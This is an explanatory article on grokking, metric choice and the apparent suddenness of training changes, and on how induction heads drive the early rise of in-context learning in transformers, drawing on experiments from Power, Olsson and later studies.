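# Grokking, sudden changes in neural network training, and whether in-context learning emerges abruptly

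## Training curves, in-context learning and three kinds of suddenness

In grokking, a neural network first gets its training examples right while still failing on examples it has not seen. Much later, often after a long period with no apparent progress, it gets the unseen ones right too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, named the pattern after finding it in small networks that filled in tables of arithmetic. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, show something related near the start of training, when their ability to use earlier text in the same input rises within a narrow window. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, linked that rise to one kind of component forming inside the network. Researchers disagree about what these jumps are, and much of the disagreement depends on which score they use and what they plot it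 against.

### How a network trains

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The arithmetic networks had roughly 400,000 weights, while large language models have billions. At each step of training, a program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the right answers. It then calculates how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. The program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This update is called a gradient step, and a training curve plots some measure of performance against the number of steps.

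A network adjusts its weights using only the training set, and researchers check it on the examples they held back, called the validation set (or test set). One of Power and colleagues' tasks was division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. In their best-known run, they trained the network on half of the 9,312 equations in the full table. The network received each number as a bare symbol, without any indication that 5 comes after 4.

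A network can do well on the training half of such a table by memorising or by generalising. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, illustrates the difference with addition modulo 5. Suppose the training set holds 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A network that memorises stores these three answers and has no basis for answering 2 + 4, while one that generalises computes the sum and gives 1. The two are indistinguishable on the training set, but the validation set separates them cleanly because its equations come from the same table and are no harder or more unusual. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) describes grokking as an abrupt switch from memorising to generalising.

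Performance itself has more than one measure. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the network's top answer is correct. Cross-entropy loss looks at the probability that the network gives to the correct answer and takes the negative natural logarithm; the unit is the nat. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 answers has a loss of ln 97, or 4.57 nats, and a network that is certain and right has a loss of zero. Now take a single question at two moments in training:

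- Correct answer at probability 0.01: loss = −ln 0.01 = 4.61 nats, and the top answer is wrong.
- Correct answer at 0.45, one rival at 0.50: loss = −ln 0.45 = 0.80 nats, and the top answer is still wrong.

The loss has fallen by almost four nats, but accuracy has not changed. If the correct answer and its rival then trade places, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, the loss drops by only another tenth of a nat, to 0.69, but the question now counts as right. If this happened to every question in the validation set at about the same step, accuracy would leap from 0 to 100 percent while the loss hardly changed. Zhao concludes that accuracy is often the right final measure but a poor way to track progress during training. Tracking progress requires a continuous metric, one that changes slightly when the probabilities change slightly. Loss, however, has no upper limit. When the network gives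 the correct answer a one-in-a-million chance, the loss on that question is 13.8 nats, so a minority of confident mistakes can raise the average loss while accuracy holds steady or improves.

One more ingredient matters for grokking in particular. Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at every step, whatever the examples are. On paper it usually appears as a penalty, so that training minimises

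loss + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

where λ sets the strength. With the settings that Power and colleagues used for most of their experiments, the rule takes a thousandth off each weight per step. A weight that the examples did nothing to sustain would fall to 37 percent of its starting value within 1,000 steps. This gives training somewhere to go after the network has fitted its examples. The loss is then close to zero and so is its gradient, but the decay carries on, and two networks with identical training performance are no longer equivalent if one of them needs larger weights.

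### Layers and attention heads

Nearly all the networks in this debate are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (in the arithmetic tasks, single symbols), and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Each layer in a stack computes something from these lists and adds the result to them, so later layers can use earlier results. After the last layer, the network turns the list at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

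A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. For a given position, a head compares a "query" computed there with a "key" computed at every position up to and including that one. It turns the matches into weights that add up to one, then brings in a weighted average of the contents of those positions. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the numbers at each position separately. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internals of networks, attention usually routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve stored facts.

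Stacking layers lets two attention heads do together what neither could do alone. An induction head, which Olsson and colleagues studied, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In an ordinary transformer, this requires a second head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the token before it, so a one-layer transformer cannot form an induction head. A circuit is a set of weights and components, like this pair of heads, that together carry out one identifiable computation.

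### Two senses of in-context learning

In-context learning means improving a prediction by using earlier text in the same input, without changing the weights. Olsson and colleagues distinguish two uses of the term.

In the narrower sense, in-context learning means few-shot learning, which is doing a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Given "dog: chien, house: maison, bread:", a capable model continues with "pain", although it was never told to translate into French and its weights don't change. Researchers usually score few-shot learning task by task, often by whether the answer is exactly right.

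The broader sense of in-context learning is falling loss at later tokens. In a magazine article about a botanist named Ferreira, for example, the model can do little better than spread its probability over thousands of surnames when the name first appears. Several paragraphs later, after "Dr", the name is easy to predict. The article's vocabulary, subject and punctuation also become easier to predict, so on average a model predicts the 500th token of a text better than the 50th. The in-context learning score is the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th. (Olsson and colleagues write the subtraction in both orders; in this one, a higher score means more in-context learning.) A score of 0.4 nats would mean that the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position as at the earlier one. Olsson and colleagues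 admit that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary. By the 50th token the language and type of document are clear, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token texts in the experiments.

Neither measure can replace the other. The score covers all text and requires no choice of task, but it cannot isolate any particular ability. A model could get much of its score by repeating names and phrases and still fail at the French example. Because the score is a difference between two positions, it can also stay the same while the model improves at both.

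### Jumps over steps, sizes and data

Whether a change is sudden depends on the axis it is measured along. Researchers in this field use at least three axes, and a claim about one does not carry over to the others.

When a curve is plotted against training time, every point is the same network at a different moment. Power and colleagues describe a jump in validation accuracy on such a curve, and Olsson and colleagues describe one in the in-context learning score. However, the arithmetic networks trained repeatedly on the same few thousand equations, whereas a language model trains mostly on new text, so more steps also mean more data. Barez and colleagues list the number of passes over the data, dataset size and weight decay among the reasons for not assuming that numbers from grokking experiments transfer to language models.

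When performance is plotted against model size, each point is a different model, usually one that has finished training. The phrase "emergent abilities" refers to jumps in this kind of plot. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei and colleagues, applies it to abilities on which models perform near chance up to some critical scale and well above chance beyond it, a change that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Schaeffer and colleagues, attributes such jumps to the researcher's choice of metric, in a passage reproduced in the review *Emergence* (2025). A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still presents the two papers side by side. Wei's main plots use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into a model, as the horizontal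 axis. Models with more compute tend to have more weights and often train on more text, so a step to the right can change several things at once.

Along the third axis, the amount or variety of data grows while the network's design stays the same. None of the three papers presents a jump of this kind as its main result. Power and colleagues come closest. They vary the share of the table used for training, but find that, within the range where the network generalises at all, this mainly changes how long it takes to do so. Zhao describes a clearer case from theory, in which a simplified transformer trains on prompts that each pose a small regression problem, where it must infer a straight-line relation from examples. The transformer memorises the training problems when there are few distinct ones, but handles new problems when there is enough variety, and the boundary between these two regimes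 follows from the mathematics.

The same quantity can change abruptly during training but hardly at all with model size. Olsson and colleagues found that the in-context learning score rose abruptly during training, then settled at about the same level in models of very different sizes, except those with a single layer. The argument from metrics concerned comparisons between models. It may well apply to training steps too, where accuracy can hide progress just as easily, but that requires separate evidence.

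The term "phase transition" causes some confusion because researchers define it differently. Barez and colleagues use it for any qualitative shift in a network's behaviour or internals. Physicists use it only for a change between regimes that becomes sharper as the system grows, and Zhao warns that a steep curve from one finite training run cannot establish this. "Phase change" is the safer term for an abrupt change during training that has not been shown to sharpen as the system grows.

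### Lateness, sharpness and the logarithmic axis

A jump can be late without being sharp. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, separate the two by fitting the same S-shaped curve to training accuracy and to validation accuracy. If the midpoints of the two rises fall at steps t_train and t_val, the relative delay is

m = t_val / t_train − 1,

and sharpness is the slope of the validation curve at its midpoint, either taken alone or divided by the slope of the training curve. A network that reaches the first midpoint at step 1,000 and the second at step 50,000 has a delay of 49, however quickly or slowly the second rise proceeds. In both of the settings they tried, one a linear model and the other a small network that had to judge whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, longer delays went with gentler rises.

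Many published plots would hide this, because they show time on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples: the stretch from step 10 to step 100 is as wide as the stretch from 10,000 to 100,000. There is a good reason for the choice, since the delay can span several powers of ten and an ordinary axis would squash everything early into the left margin. But the slope one sees on such an axis is proportional to the true slope multiplied by the time at which it occurs, so late rises look steeper than they are and early ones look flatter. An invented run of 100,000 steps shows both effects on one curve:

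| Step | Accuracy | Position on an ordinary axis | Position on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% of the width | 0% of the width |
| 10 | 20% | 0.01% | 20% |
| 100 | 40% | 0.1% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 1% | 60% |
| 50,000 | 60% | 50% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the linear axis, the curve rises steeply at the left edge, stays level until the middle of the plot, and then climbs gradually. On the logarithmic axis, it rises gently over more than half the plot and ends with a steep climb, even though the first rise is, on average, 75 times as fast as the second. The best-known grokking plot uses a logarithmic axis. Power and colleagues report that validation accuracy barely improves before step 100,000 and approaches its maximum near step 1,000,000, so the rise may take up as much as nine-tenths of the run. The delay is real on either axis, but much of that curve's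 steepness comes from the logarithmic scale.

### What the jumps might be

A jump may mark a real reorganisation, in which the network acquires a new circuit that changes its behaviour. This is how Olsson and colleagues interpret the early change in language models. Alternatively, the network may improve smoothly while a coarse score makes the improvement look like a jump, a view that extends the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues from model sizes to training steps. A third possibility, which Barez and colleagues illustrate with grokking, is that the network builds its general solution gradually during the plateau, and performance leaps only when that solution takes over from the memorised one.

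## The case for sudden generalisation: grokking

The clearest evidence that a network can change how it solves a task late in training comes from experiments on small tables of arithmetic. How much we can conclude from this evidence depends on the details of the experiments and on how often the same change occurs with other data, models and random starting points.

### Division modulo 97 and other tables

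Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads on tables of equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is an operation, to predict c. The network could learn what a symbol stood for only from the equations containing it, as a Sudoku player works out an empty cell from the filled ones.

In the run on division modulo 97, training accuracy was near perfect before step 1,000, but validation accuracy only began to rise around step 100,000 and finished rising near step 1,000,000. Validation loss rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000 before it began to fall, so it was not steadily improving while validation accuracy stayed flat. Growing confidence in wrong answers is enough to cause such a rise.

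Power and colleagues designed this run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. They normally used weight decay and stopped after 100,000 steps, but here they switched weight decay off and allowed up to a million steps. The run is therefore a poor guide to the usual length of the delay. It does show that grokking can happen without weight decay, even though several explanations of the delay rely on weight decay.

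In these experiments, grokking, or delayed generalisation, was typical of all the operations, but only when the training set was close to the minimum size the network needed to generalise in the time allowed. With larger training sets, the training and validation curves stayed closer together.

### Less data, longer delay

To measure how the amount of training data affects generalisation, Power and colleagues used S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Each equation combines two rearrangements by doing one after the other, so the full table has 14,400 equations. They trained with seven random seeds (a seed fixes the random parts of a run, such as the starting weights) and recorded the median number of steps to reach 99 percent validation accuracy. When the training set held between 25 and 30 percent of the table, removing one percentage point, or 144 equations, raised that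 median by 40 to 50 percent.

These increases compound, so removing five percentage points of data multiplies the time to generalise by roughly six (between 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4 and 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6). A network that needs 50,000 steps with 30 percent of the table would need about 300,000 with 25 percent. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to shrink with less data, because there was less to memorise.

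Less data delays generalisation here but does not lower the accuracy a network eventually reaches, so a fixed limit on training steps can itself create a jump. If a researcher stops every run at 100,000 steps and plots accuracy at that step against the amount of data, accuracy will rise steeply around the smallest amount of data that lets networks generalise within the limit. Changing the limit will move the rise.

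On S5, with training limited to 100,000 steps, every method fitted the training set, but weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, but less. Adding noise to the updates or the weights helped too. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had to fall within a range of about one order of magnitude. Without any of these techniques, the network still generalised to some extent if it was trained on a large enough share of the table.

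The amount of data needed also depended on the operation. Operations that give the same result in either order, such as addition, tended to need less data than similar ones that do not, such as subtraction. The network even learned a rule that divides if the second number is odd and subtracts if it is even. But it failed on some operations. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorised its training equations but never generalised within the time allowed, even with 95 percent of the table. Long training therefore produces a jump only if the table contains a pattern that this network can find.

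### Grokking without a neural network

The same delay can occur in much simpler models. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. The result required carefully arranged conditions, including weight decay. The model had two training examples and four inputs, three of them spurious, and its starting weights favoured each spurious input over the useful one by a factor of 1,800. Validation accuracy stayed well below training accuracy from about the 20th pass over the data to the 1,000th, and had caught up by around the 2,000th.

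Gaussian processes, which predict a new case from its similarity to known ones, generalised late even from ordinary starting settings, though again only with a penalty on complexity. Miller and colleagues also lengthened the delay in a small neural network by adding random bits to the inputs of arithmetic problems. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of added bits.

They count gradual rises as grokking and do not require perfect validation accuracy, so their results are more about late generalisation than sudden generalisation. But a long delay alone does not prove that a network has built a circuit, since the delay also occurs in linear regression, which has no layers in which a circuit could form.

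### Chaining facts

Arithmetic tables are far from what language models do. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied a somewhat closer task, answering questions that require two facts. To complete "Barack's wife was born in", a model must have learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, and combine the two without writing down the intermediate step. The researchers invented 2,000 entities, each linked to others by 20 relations, which gives 40,000 single facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all of these facts and on a sample of the two-step conclusions that follow from 95 percent of them.

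The network passed 99 percent training accuracy at about step 14,000. Its accuracy on unseen conclusions of the same kind had not exceeded 9.2 percent by then, but became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. The network made no progress, even after 2 million steps, on conclusions from the remaining 5 percent of facts, which it had seen only individually, never in a chain. A second task, comparing two entities on an attribute such as age, also produced grokking, and there the network did generalise to facts it had seen only individually. Grokking therefore does not guarantee that a network has learned a rule it can apply to all the facts it has learned.

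Wang and colleagues also dispute the role of data size. The delay before generalisation shrank as they raised the number of two-step conclusions per single fact. At a ratio of 18 to 1, the network reached 96.7 percent on unseen conclusions before it had finished fitting the training set. But when they held the ratio fixed and enlarged the dataset, the delay stayed about the same. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its quantity. The S5 experiments could not have separated the two, because a larger training set drawn from a table of fixed size also covers more of the table.

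*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed up with a world of the same size and a transformer that shares weights between layers, so that a fact stored once is available for either step of a chain. This network did learn to chain facts that it had seen only individually in training. It fitted the training set by about step 100,000, and its answers to the new chains stabilised after step 1,000,000. When the researchers added training examples that used those facts in both positions, the network learned to chain them within 300,000 steps. It used the same internal route, recovering the connecting entity (Michelle, in the example) in its middle layers. The researchers describe grokking as slowly bringing facts with sparse training coverage into a route that already exists, rather than suddenly acquiring a new way to reason.

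They also produced what they call fake grokking, which shows that two networks can have the same training curve but have learned different things. When they added extra examples for the second position only, accuracy still rose long after the network had fitted its training data, but the network no longer reached its answers through the connecting entity. When taught 2,000 new facts, it memorised them but could not combine them with old ones. Networks that did use the connecting entity could, but only when the new fact came first in the chain.

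*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages in a similar invented world: the model memorises, then generalises to familiar kinds of combination, and finally generalises across distributions. When a task has stages like these, the point at which a model is said to generalise depends on which test the researcher chose.

### Language models during pretraining

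In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of which it sees about once. Pretraining has no small training set that the model can fit completely and no matching set of held-out answers, so researchers have to redefine grokking before they can look for it there.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten evenly spaced snapshots of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They took 10,000 training texts and 10,000 test questions in each of four areas (mathematics, code, common sense and scientific knowledge). They counted a text as memorised once its loss had fallen below a threshold and stayed near its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each snapshot to follow instructions and then scored it on the questions. They report "local grokking", in which accuracy on a group of questions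 rose sharply after the loss on a paired group of similar texts had levelled off. The lag was longer for texts that the model had memorised later. They found no general grokking, in which the model memorises most of the data at one time and later improves on most questions at once.

Much of the suddenness here comes from the method. Li and colleagues grouped questions by the snapshot from which the model consistently answered them correctly, so each group's accuracy jumps at that snapshot even if the model improved gradually overall. The grouping does not determine the lag between memorisation and generalisation, but they focused on texts memorised early, which leaves more time for a lag. They also define memorisation broadly. As they acknowledge, a model can have a low loss on text it has not yet read, which earlier work might have called generalisation.

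Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern, and that the OLMoE study had no validation split. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. As a substitute for a validation split, they divided the pairs into exposed and unexposed. A pair was exposed if either version of the phrase containing the contrast appeared word for word in the training text, and unexposed otherwise. They measured the delay as the number of steps between 80 percent accuracy on exposed pairs and 80 percent on unexposed ones.

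In the 60-million-weight model, the delay was between 100 and 900 steps on five grammatical patterns. Randomly dividing the same pairs into groups of the same sizes did not reproduce it. However, the five patterns were selected from 67 sets of sentence pairs. Six sets met the conditions for measuring a delay, and the researchers dropped one of them from the main analysis because it showed none. Word frequency is a simpler possible explanation for the delay, and the random divisions cannot rule it out. Phrases that appear word for word in a limited sample of text tend to consist of common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words first. A pair also counted as exposed if its phrase occurred anywhere in the 2,000 steps, possibly after the model had already begun to get it right.

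Muckatira and colleagues call their finding an analogue of grokking, and "analogue" seems the right word. The unexposed pairs involve new phrases in grammar the model has already seen, and the lag of a few hundred steps is far shorter than the thousandfold delay in the division run. Neither study shows a large language model exhausting its training data, stalling, and then generalising across all tasks.

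### How often networks grok

Most of the famous curves come from single runs or a handful. Several studies from 2026 instead repeated the experiment many times and counted. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, used a transformer with only 11,856 weights, small enough to train hundreds of times, on addition modulo 10. With 80 of the 100 possible equations for training, the share of runs that succeeded depended heavily on weight decay:

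| Weight decay | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 1.0 | 0% |

Ootani then changed only the number of processor threads, from one to four. This alters the order in which the computer adds numbers, and hence the rounding in the last digits. Out of 300 seeds, 49 switched between success and failure, but the total number of successes changed little, from 74 to 81. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor switched 19 of 100 seeds, and the totals were again almost the same, at 86 and 85. So a set-up's success rate is stable even though a single run's outcome may change with such details, and anyone comparing one run per condition could easily mistake luck for an effect. Ootani nearly did so, because in early results the graphics processor seemed to suppress grokking.

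These runs only loosely fit the original description of grokking. Ootani counts a run as successful if held-out accuracy ever reaches 70 percent, and training accuracy was only briefly ahead. Peak accuracy is also a generous measure with so few test equations. In a follow-up, *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) warns that the best of some 150 checks on 30 equations can be high by chance, and requires 70 percent on two checks in a row.

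The follow-up trained networks of about 12,000, 1 million and 50 million weights from scratch, with 12 seeds per condition and criteria fixed in advance. Larger networks did not grok more reliably. In one experiment, Ootani gave some symbols different meanings depending on whether they came first or second in the equation. With a moderate mismatch, 7 of the 12 smallest networks generalised within 15,000 passes over the data, compared with 2 of the 12 middle-sized networks and none of the largest. With lower learning rates and training three times as long, at most 1 in 12 of the large networks generalised. With no mismatch, all 12 networks generalised at every size. On ordinary addition, every run with weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 generalised at all three sizes. The failure at high weight decay did not reappear, although 0.3 was the highest value tested.

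The effect of architecture is hard to separate from that of such settings. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) compared a transformer with standalone multi-layer perceptrons, training on 20 percent of the table for addition modulo 97. Two-layer perceptrons grokked in four of five runs, with delays from 20,000 to 210,000 steps. Four-layer ones failed in all five, and eight-layer ones succeeded in three of five. Depth did not clearly cause the failures, since the eight-layer networks were also wider and had extra components to stabilise training. In another experiment, four-layer perceptrons with twice the width, a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay succeeded in all five runs. With settings tuned separately for each architecture, the transformer's average delay was 1.11 times the perceptron's, down from 2.18 times in an earlier comparison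 with poorer settings.

Manir and Rupa describe validation accuracy during the plateau in their baseline run as near chance, at about 19.9 percent, but a guess among 97 answers would be right about 1 percent of the time. The accuracy is probably higher because their perceptron first adds the representations of the two numbers, so 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 look identical to the rest of the network. With a fifth of the table in the training set, about a fifth of the held-out equations are ones the network has memorised with the numbers swapped.

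The widest survey, Kataria's *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), varied network width, data, learning rate and weight decay across 384 combinations on two arithmetic tasks. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 (83 percent) generalised. Nearly all runs with weight decay of 1.0 or more generalised, compared with fewer than 60 percent at 0.1. Kataria calls this a sharp boundary, but the tested values are a factor of three apart, and many networks below the supposed boundary generalised anyway. More data again made networks generalise sooner, by a factor of about four for each doubling, while doubling the width made little difference.

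These success rates are not comparable with one another, because each study draws the line in a different place:

| Study | Counts as generalised when | Delay after fitting the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues, division run | validation accuracy is near perfect | close to 1,000,000 steps |
| Wang and colleagues | accuracy on unseen conclusions is near perfect | about 50 times the fitting time |
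| Manir and Rupa | validation accuracy reaches 99%, mostly within 400,000 steps | 20,000 to 210,000 steps in two-layer networks |
| Kataria | validation accuracy passes 95% within 150,000 steps | 100 to over 100,000 steps |
| Ootani, smallest network | held-out accuracy ever reaches 70% | short |

Kataria counts a run as grokking even if it generalises only 100 steps after fitting its training set, a delay in which few people would notice a plateau. Under Kataria's limit of 150,000 steps, the division run that gave grokking its name would probably count as a failure, because it had barely begun to generalise by then.

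## The case for sudden in-context learning: induction heads and the early phase change

The best-studied abrupt change in language models is an improvement in in-context learning near the start of training. Olsson and colleagues attribute it to a circuit that forms at the same time. They had already worked out how this circuit operates in very small transformers, so in addition to comparing training curves, they could change the architecture to make the circuit easier to build and remove the circuit from trained models.

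### The induction circuit

Suppose a text mentions "Dr Ferreira", continues for a few paragraphs, and then reaches "Dr" again. If each word is one token, the sequence has the form A B … A, and the circuit should predict B. It does this in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies across the identity of the token there. The position of "Ferreira" now carries two pieces of information: its own token is "Ferreira", and the token before it was "Dr".
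2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token with what the first head wrote at every earlier position. The query from the second "Dr" matches the key at "Ferreira", because the induction head computes that key from the copied "Dr". Its attention therefore lands one position after the earlier "Dr".
3. The induction head reads the token at that position, "Ferreira", and raises its probability as the next token.

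The matching step depends only on A and the copying step only on B. So unlike a stored table of which words tend to follow which, the circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

In an ordinary one-layer transformer, the attention between two positions depends only on those positions and the tokens at them. The model has no information at "Ferreira" that "Dr" came before it, so the second "Dr" has nothing to match. A one-layer model can have heads that copy earlier tokens to places where they seem plausible, but it cannot take into account how those tokens were used earlier in the text.

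Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this limit into a theorem. Their proof uses a sequence of k bits with a marker in front of one of them. The sequence ends with a second marker, so the correct prediction is the bit that followed the first. With a single layer, the attention that each bit receives from the final position cannot depend on where the first marker stands. The model must therefore squeeze all k bits into the same fixed-size summary wherever the marker is, and then recover any one of them from it. The summary needs room for at least k bits. It follows that

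(number of heads) × (numbers per position) × (bits per number)

must grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the first two factors can stay constant, and the third needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length.

The theorem does not rule out induction in every one-layer model of realistic size. Olsson and colleagues' small models had 12 heads per layer, 768 numbers per position and a context of 8,192 tokens, and 12 × 768 is 9,216, which exceeds 8,192. The evidence that such a model does not learn induction comes from training it.

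Real circuits differ somewhat from the three-step description. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the description on two-layer models without MLPs, in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with a rule that always picks the preceding position recovered 99 percent of the performance lost when the head was removed. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65 percent, and also allowing matches on two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points. This left about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, also seems to have a second version of the circuit, in which the earlier head finds the previous "Dr" and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

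Since the weights of large models are hard to read, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour. They generate 25 random tokens and repeat the sequence four times. Because the tokens are random, ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help predict them. A head's prefix matching score is the share of its attention that goes to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. To count as an induction head, the head must also raise the probability of the token it attends to.

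### The rise in 34 models

The study covers 34 transformers, with one training run each. Twelve are small models of one to six layers, half of them without MLPs, and another twelve have the same designs but were trained only on books. Six full-scale models range from 13 million to 13 billion weights, and the other four belong to an architectural experiment. No model saw the same text twice, so the rise in in-context learning cannot be a delayed shift from memorising training examples to generalising, as in grokking.

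In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score was below 0.15 nats early in training. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, then stayed there. In terms of probability, the typical advantage of the 500th token over the 50th grew from a factor of less than 1.16 to about 1.5. (On the plots, which use the opposite sign, this appears as a fall from about −0.15 to −0.4.)

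The rise does not depend on choosing the 50th and 500th tokens. Olsson and colleagues also measured how quickly loss was falling at each position in the text. Before the change, loss largely stopped falling after about the 50th token, but after the change it kept falling past that point. The score is also continuous, so unlike accuracy, it cannot make gradual progress look like a jump.

The rise looks more sudden in a longer run. The small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, and Olsson and colleagues place the change in these models at roughly 1 to 3 billion, which is a fifth of the run. They had 200 snapshots of each small model, so they could follow the rise in detail. In large models, the change takes up perhaps one or two percent of training, but there are only 14 or 15 snapshots of each, with the token count doubling between snapshots. For the four smaller full-scale models, the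 relevant snapshots fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside the window. We can see from these curves that the score was low before the window and high after it, but we can learn little about the shape of the rise in between.

The flat stretch afterwards is also hard to interpret, because the loss keeps falling at both positions. Olsson and colleagues suspect that each further reduction is harder to achieve, so new mechanisms could come to produce much of the in-context learning without changing the score.

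For the same reason, two models of different sizes can have equal scores without being equally good at using context. A two-layer model and one with 13 billion weights end up with similar scores, although the large model predicts better at every position. The large model gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, long before the 50th, and after that both models improve by roughly the same amount.

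### Four simultaneous changes

The in-context learning score is one of four things that change in the window. The attention heads are the second. In every model with more than one layer, some heads' prefix matching scores rise abruptly as the in-context learning score rises. The one-layer model forms no induction heads, and its in-context learning score never improves much.

Third, the training loss curve has a small bump. The loss normally falls more and more slowly as training proceeds, but here it briefly falls faster, which happens nowhere else in the run. Because the loss is averaged over many thousands of tokens, most abilities that interest researchers, such as arithmetic, would be far too rare to affect it visibly. The bump therefore suggests a change that affects a large share of predictions. At least in the small models, it is also where the loss curve first separates from that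 of the one-layer model.

The fourth change concerns which tokens a model predicts well. Olsson and colleagues recorded each snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. Each snapshot is therefore a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and training traces a path through that space. They drew the path in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most. Two models with the same average loss could be far apart on this plot because they do well on different tokens. The path turns sharply in the same window, except in the one-layer model.

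The opening of *Harry Potter* illustrates the phase change. "Dursleys" appears several times, split into tokens of which the last is "leys". During the change, the model becomes much better at predicting "leys", because it can copy the ending from an earlier occurrence. It also becomes worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter". The first two times "Mrs" appears, "Dursley" follows, so after the change the model wrongly predicts "Dursley" again and its loss on "Potter" goes up. A general improvement in the model's English would not explain why it gets worse where copying is misleading. This is only one passage, and the researchers present it as an anecdote, but their experiments with removing heads support the same conclusion across the 10,000 tokens.

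The four changes happened together, which is suggestive, but two features of the study weaken this evidence. The researchers chose the window's boundaries from the slope of the in-context learning score, so the other three curves have to match a period chosen from that score. All models trained on a given dataset also read the same text in the same order, which could have helped to synchronise them. The small models trained only on books went through the same change, so it does not depend on one dataset.

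The training schedule may also have influenced the change. Olsson and colleagues see no scheduled adjustment that could have triggered it. In the small models, however, the learning rate was still increasing over the first 1.5 billion tokens, a period that overlaps with the start of the rise.

A common cause is harder to rule out. At this point in training, the network may be learning a general ability to use one layer's output in another. Induction heads would be one result, but other mechanisms that combine several heads could form at the same time and account for part of the higher score. Training curves alone cannot separate these possibilities, so Olsson and colleagues intervened on the models.

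### Smeared keys

Their first intervention was to give the model the previous-token step for free. In an ordinary attention head, the key at position j comes from what the model holds at position j. In the modified version, each head h blends it with the key from the position before:

new key at j = σ(αʰ) × (key at j) + (1 − σ(αʰ)) × (key at j − 1).

Here αʰ is one extra trainable number per head, and σ is a function that converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The head is ordinary when σ(αʰ) = 1, but when σ(αʰ) = 0, the key at "Ferreira" is the key of "Dr", so the second "Dr" can match it without help from an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues call this a smeared key, and it makes an induction head possible in a single layer.

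If induction heads cause the rise in in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should now show it, and deeper models might show it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, while an ordinary one-layer model trained the same way did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than the ordinary two-layer model. Because the training schedule was identical within each pair, the learning rate increase cannot explain the difference.

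The smeared-key experiment provides the most direct evidence on whether the circuit causes the rise in in-context learning. It alters whether and when the circuit can form, and in-context learning changes with it. As Barez and colleagues point out, removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on it at that moment, not that the head's formation gave rise to the ability.

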